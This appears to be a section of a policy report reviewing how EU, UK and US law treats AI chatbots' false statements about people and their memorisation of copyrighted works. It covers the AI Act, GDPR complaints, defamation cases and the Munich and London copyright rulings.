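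| Testing | EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, with accuracy figures in their instructions | Not yet; planned for December 2027 |
| Testing | White House accord | Six companies hire outside auditors | Voluntary; due by 31 December |
| Disclosure | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
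| Disclosure | California's AB 2013 | A public description of training data | In force |
| Liability | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Fines and compensation, including for inaccurate personal data | In force |
| Liability | Copyright and defamation law | Damages and court orders | In force, but courts are still deciding how they apply to AI |
| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury or damage caused by defective software | Covers products first sold after 9 December 2026 |

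The Product Liability Directive could help a patient injured by a chatbot's wrong drug dose, but not a lawyer fined for filing invented citations, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must document how it trained and tested a model, including the evaluation results, and give regulators this documentation on request. It must also provide information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to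 comply.

Developers do not have to publish the evaluation results. A regulator could therefore obtain a memorisation rate that a developer left out of its system card, if the developer had measured one.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers to test for large-scale harms in any model that poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer could meet this requirement without measuring how often its model gets facts such as birthdays wrong.

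Under the Commission's July 2025 template for the training-data summary, providers list the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer domains. A newspaper may find its website on the list, but a novelist usually can't tell from the summary whether a particular book was in the data. The summary also doesn't show how much the model memorised.

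Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to the copyright chapter promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against output that unlawfully reproduces training content. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms of use and to accept complaints from copyright owners.

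The code doesn't specify a test, so it leaves open whether a filter that blocks exact copies but lets near-copies through is good enough. The commitment applies even when another company builds the model into its own product. A developer that relies on a filter in its own chatbot therefore needs another safeguard for customers who use the model without that filter.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to measure confabulation, but it covers only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

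### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer has an incentive to argue that its finished model contains no personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that a language model's weights do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position in Opinion 28/2024 that December.

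Under the Board's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they intended to

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model open to the public therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use.

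The Board expects developers to document how they selected and cleaned the data, any use of methods such as differential privacy, and the model's resistance to current attacks. These attacks include membership inference, reproduction of training data and reconstruction of records. A regulator that finds the documentation inadequate can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted data from the model.

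The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant", but it explicitly includes probabilistic extraction. A test with greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence on its own, since it can miss personal details that repeated sampling would reveal. Cheap attacks, such as the 2023 extraction of training data from ChatGPT for $200, also count as means that people are likely to use.

The opinion is guidance, not legislation, but national regulators are expected to follow it. If a model fails the test, the GDPR applies to the model itself as well as to its training and output. People could then ask the developer to erase or correct their data, which is technically hard to do in a model's weights.

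### Complaints about false statements

The GDPR's accuracy principle requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. The privacy group noyb has used this principle to challenge confabulations about individuals.

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

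The second complaint, which noyb made in Norway in March 2025, was more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model.

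Neither complaint appears to have produced a decision on accuracy by early December 2026. Italy's regulator also cited inaccurate output when it temporarily stopped ChatGPT in March 2023. It later imposed a €15 million fine, mainly on other grounds, including the lack of a legal basis for training. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of the European Data Protection Board concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It's less clear how a developer would correct a mistake. If a model gives a different wrong birthday each time, its weights may not contain a specific false date to delete. The developer could train the model to abstain, or could block the question, but blocking a person's name also suppresses true statements about them and about anyone who shares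 the name.

### State laws and the White House accord

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level description of the data used to train any generative AI system offered to Californians and released since 2022. They must state, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted material. They don't have to list individual works or report how much the model memorised. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI challenges it.

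Some states also limit the defences companies can use. In Utah, a business accused of breaking consumer protection law can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the false statement. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Under both laws, whoever brings the case must still prove the rest of the claim, so a confabulation isn't automatically unlawful.

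Ordinary consumer law can also apply to misleading claims about hallucination rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold Texas hospitals software that summarises patient records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed either to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor check them. Even if a test found no severe hallucinations, it would need to cover about 300,000 summaries to support the advertised rate.

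The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December to implement the September accord with President Trump. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to assume that auditors will check error rates or extraction tests.

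### Defamation

In the leading US case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary wrongly stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it.

In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation case without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its earlier message that it could not open the document. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no damage. European regulators, however, consider such warnings insufficient under the accuracy principle.

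The ruling does not bind other states, and a case could end differently if readers believed the falsehood. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI-generated search summary stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a false claim that he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot, and the two sides settled in August 2025. According to *The New York Times*, no US case of this kind had reached a jury by November 2025.

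In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued an interim order forbidding xAI to repeat its chatbot Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign group. An interim order requires less proof than a final judgment, and this one did not award damages.

### Two judgments on whether a model contains a copy

When a chatbot prints a song's lyrics, the output may infringe copyright. If the model also contains a copy, the developer may be liable even when no user asks for the song. Courts in Munich and London reached different results within a week of each other on whether a model contains a copy.

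| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 | High Court of England and Wales, 4 November 2025 |
| Type of model | Language models behind ChatGPT | Image generator, Stable Diffusion |
| Works at issue | Nine German song lyrics | Getty's photographs |
| Evidence from outputs | Simple requests returned lyrics largely word for word | Getty had dropped its claim about outputs |
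| Does the model contain a copy? | Yes | No |
| Appeal | Pending | Before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. They reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the matching output to be coincidental. A comparison with similar songs released after the models were trained would have shown how often that reasoning wrongly identifies memorisation.

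The court dismissed another GEMA claim, this one about confabulation, that attributing altered lyrics to the real songwriters violated their personality rights (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). Generated lyrics can therefore raise a copyright question if they are accurate or a reputational one if they are altered.

Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that the judges acknowledged how hard it is to remove data from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Complying may require output filters, licences or retraining. A filter alone may not be enough if an appeal court agrees that the weights contain a copy.

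In the English case, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned its training claim. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it involved copying, even if it no longer contained any photographs.

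In Getty Images' UK High Court case against Stability AI, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible object such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)" (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

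That finding reflects the evidence at the trial. According to Lemley and Cooper, other researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, so the judgment does not establish that image generators never memorise. The two courts could both be right on their facts, because only one was shown outputs that reproduced the works.

In a later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a novel question of law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was about to argue its case before the Court of Appeal. The court appears not to have given judgment by early December. A win for Getty would widen the legal definition of "infringing copy", but it would not show that Stable Diffusion had memorised a photograph.

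### The second Munich ruling and the EU's highest court

On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The German news report *KI-Urteil* (2026) says that Suno must disclose related profits, that any damages are still undecided, and that neither this ruling nor the OpenAI one is final.

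The Suno ruling goes further. According to Conventus Law, the judges held that a model memorises a work if its parameters retain at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns a model normally learns. An exact copy isn't necessary. Suno argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. The judges replied that GEMA had claimed only that the model held the six songs at issue, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in training. The research on repetition supports this last point.

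The Munich judges in the OpenAI case noted that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice might clarify the law, according to IRIS, a European legal newsletter. That now looks less likely. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on articles from the claimant, the Hungarian publisher Like Company. Szpunar still concluded, provisionally, that training involves acts of reproduction.

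Szpunar considered the use of live web pages more relevant to the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that a chatbot that retrieves and reuses press articles to answer questions may, in some circumstances, infringe publishers' rights. Turning on search can therefore reduce confabulation but create a copyright risk unrelated to memorisation. The judges don't have to follow the opinion.

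### Probabilistic copies

US courts have not yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorised. In their 2026 analysis, Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the copyright cases they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026.

Their argument starts from the US Copyright Act, under which a copy is an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. A compressed music file qualifies, even though it looks nothing like the song, because it produces the same sound every time. Microsoft Word has every letter needed to type *Hamlet* but does not contain the play, because the user would have to supply the text.

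Lemley and Cooper place a model somewhere between these examples, depending on the work. Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short prompt, with the same result each time, so a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. Researchers could extract almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so the model probably doesn't contain a copy of it.

The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only once in, say, 1,000 attempts. The other 999 outputs were not stored in the model, which would otherwise have to contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It would then be odd to treat the one remaining output as stored just because it matches a book. On this view, the model holds ingredients and makes the copy only when it generates the text.

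Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that a work that takes thousands of attempts to extract is not a copy in the legal sense, even if the model has memorised it. They also give the best reason to doubt this. A memorised passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while every alternative has a probability of 1 in 100 million, in which case beam search may find the passage on the first run. The same model could therefore seem to contain a copy under one extraction procedure and not under another.

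This approach would fit the outcomes of both 2025 judgments, since simple requests produced the lyrics in one case and Getty relied on no outputs in the other. It fits the Suno ruling less well. If a matched comparison identifies a passage as memorised but nobody could extract it in practice, Lemley and Cooper would probably not consider it a copy, while the Suno judges' definition could include it.

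If a model contains a copy of a copyrighted work, every download of its weights makes another, so developers of open-weight models could face larger claims than companies that keep their weights private. A court could also order the model destroyed. But a developer might still avoid liability by showing that the copy is trivial because users can't practically reach it, or that it is fair use. Two federal judges applied fair use, a US exception, to training in 2025. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on whether a model produces infringing output, but they doubt that current law allows it.

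### Reporting leaks and malfunctions

Duties to report incidents cover only some failures. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A large leak of personal data might qualify, but an ordinary wrong answer would not. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach that poses a risk to people. It defines a breach as a failure of security, and it is debatable whether that includes a chatbot revealing a memorised phone number in reply to a normal question.

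California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so developers would not have to report invented citations or song lyrics reproduced from training data under it.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, so it could include an attack that extracts training data or a harmful confabulation. NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do. So far, it has published participants' views and plans for further work, but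 has not created a duty to report incidents.

On 9 November, NIST published a draft taxonomy by Hamin and four co-authors that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include "privacy breach". NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A shared vocabulary could make reports of training-data leaks easier to compare, for instance by distinguishing an attacker who has the model's weights from one who can only send prompts. Like the actions in AI 600-1, the draft creates no legal duty. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.
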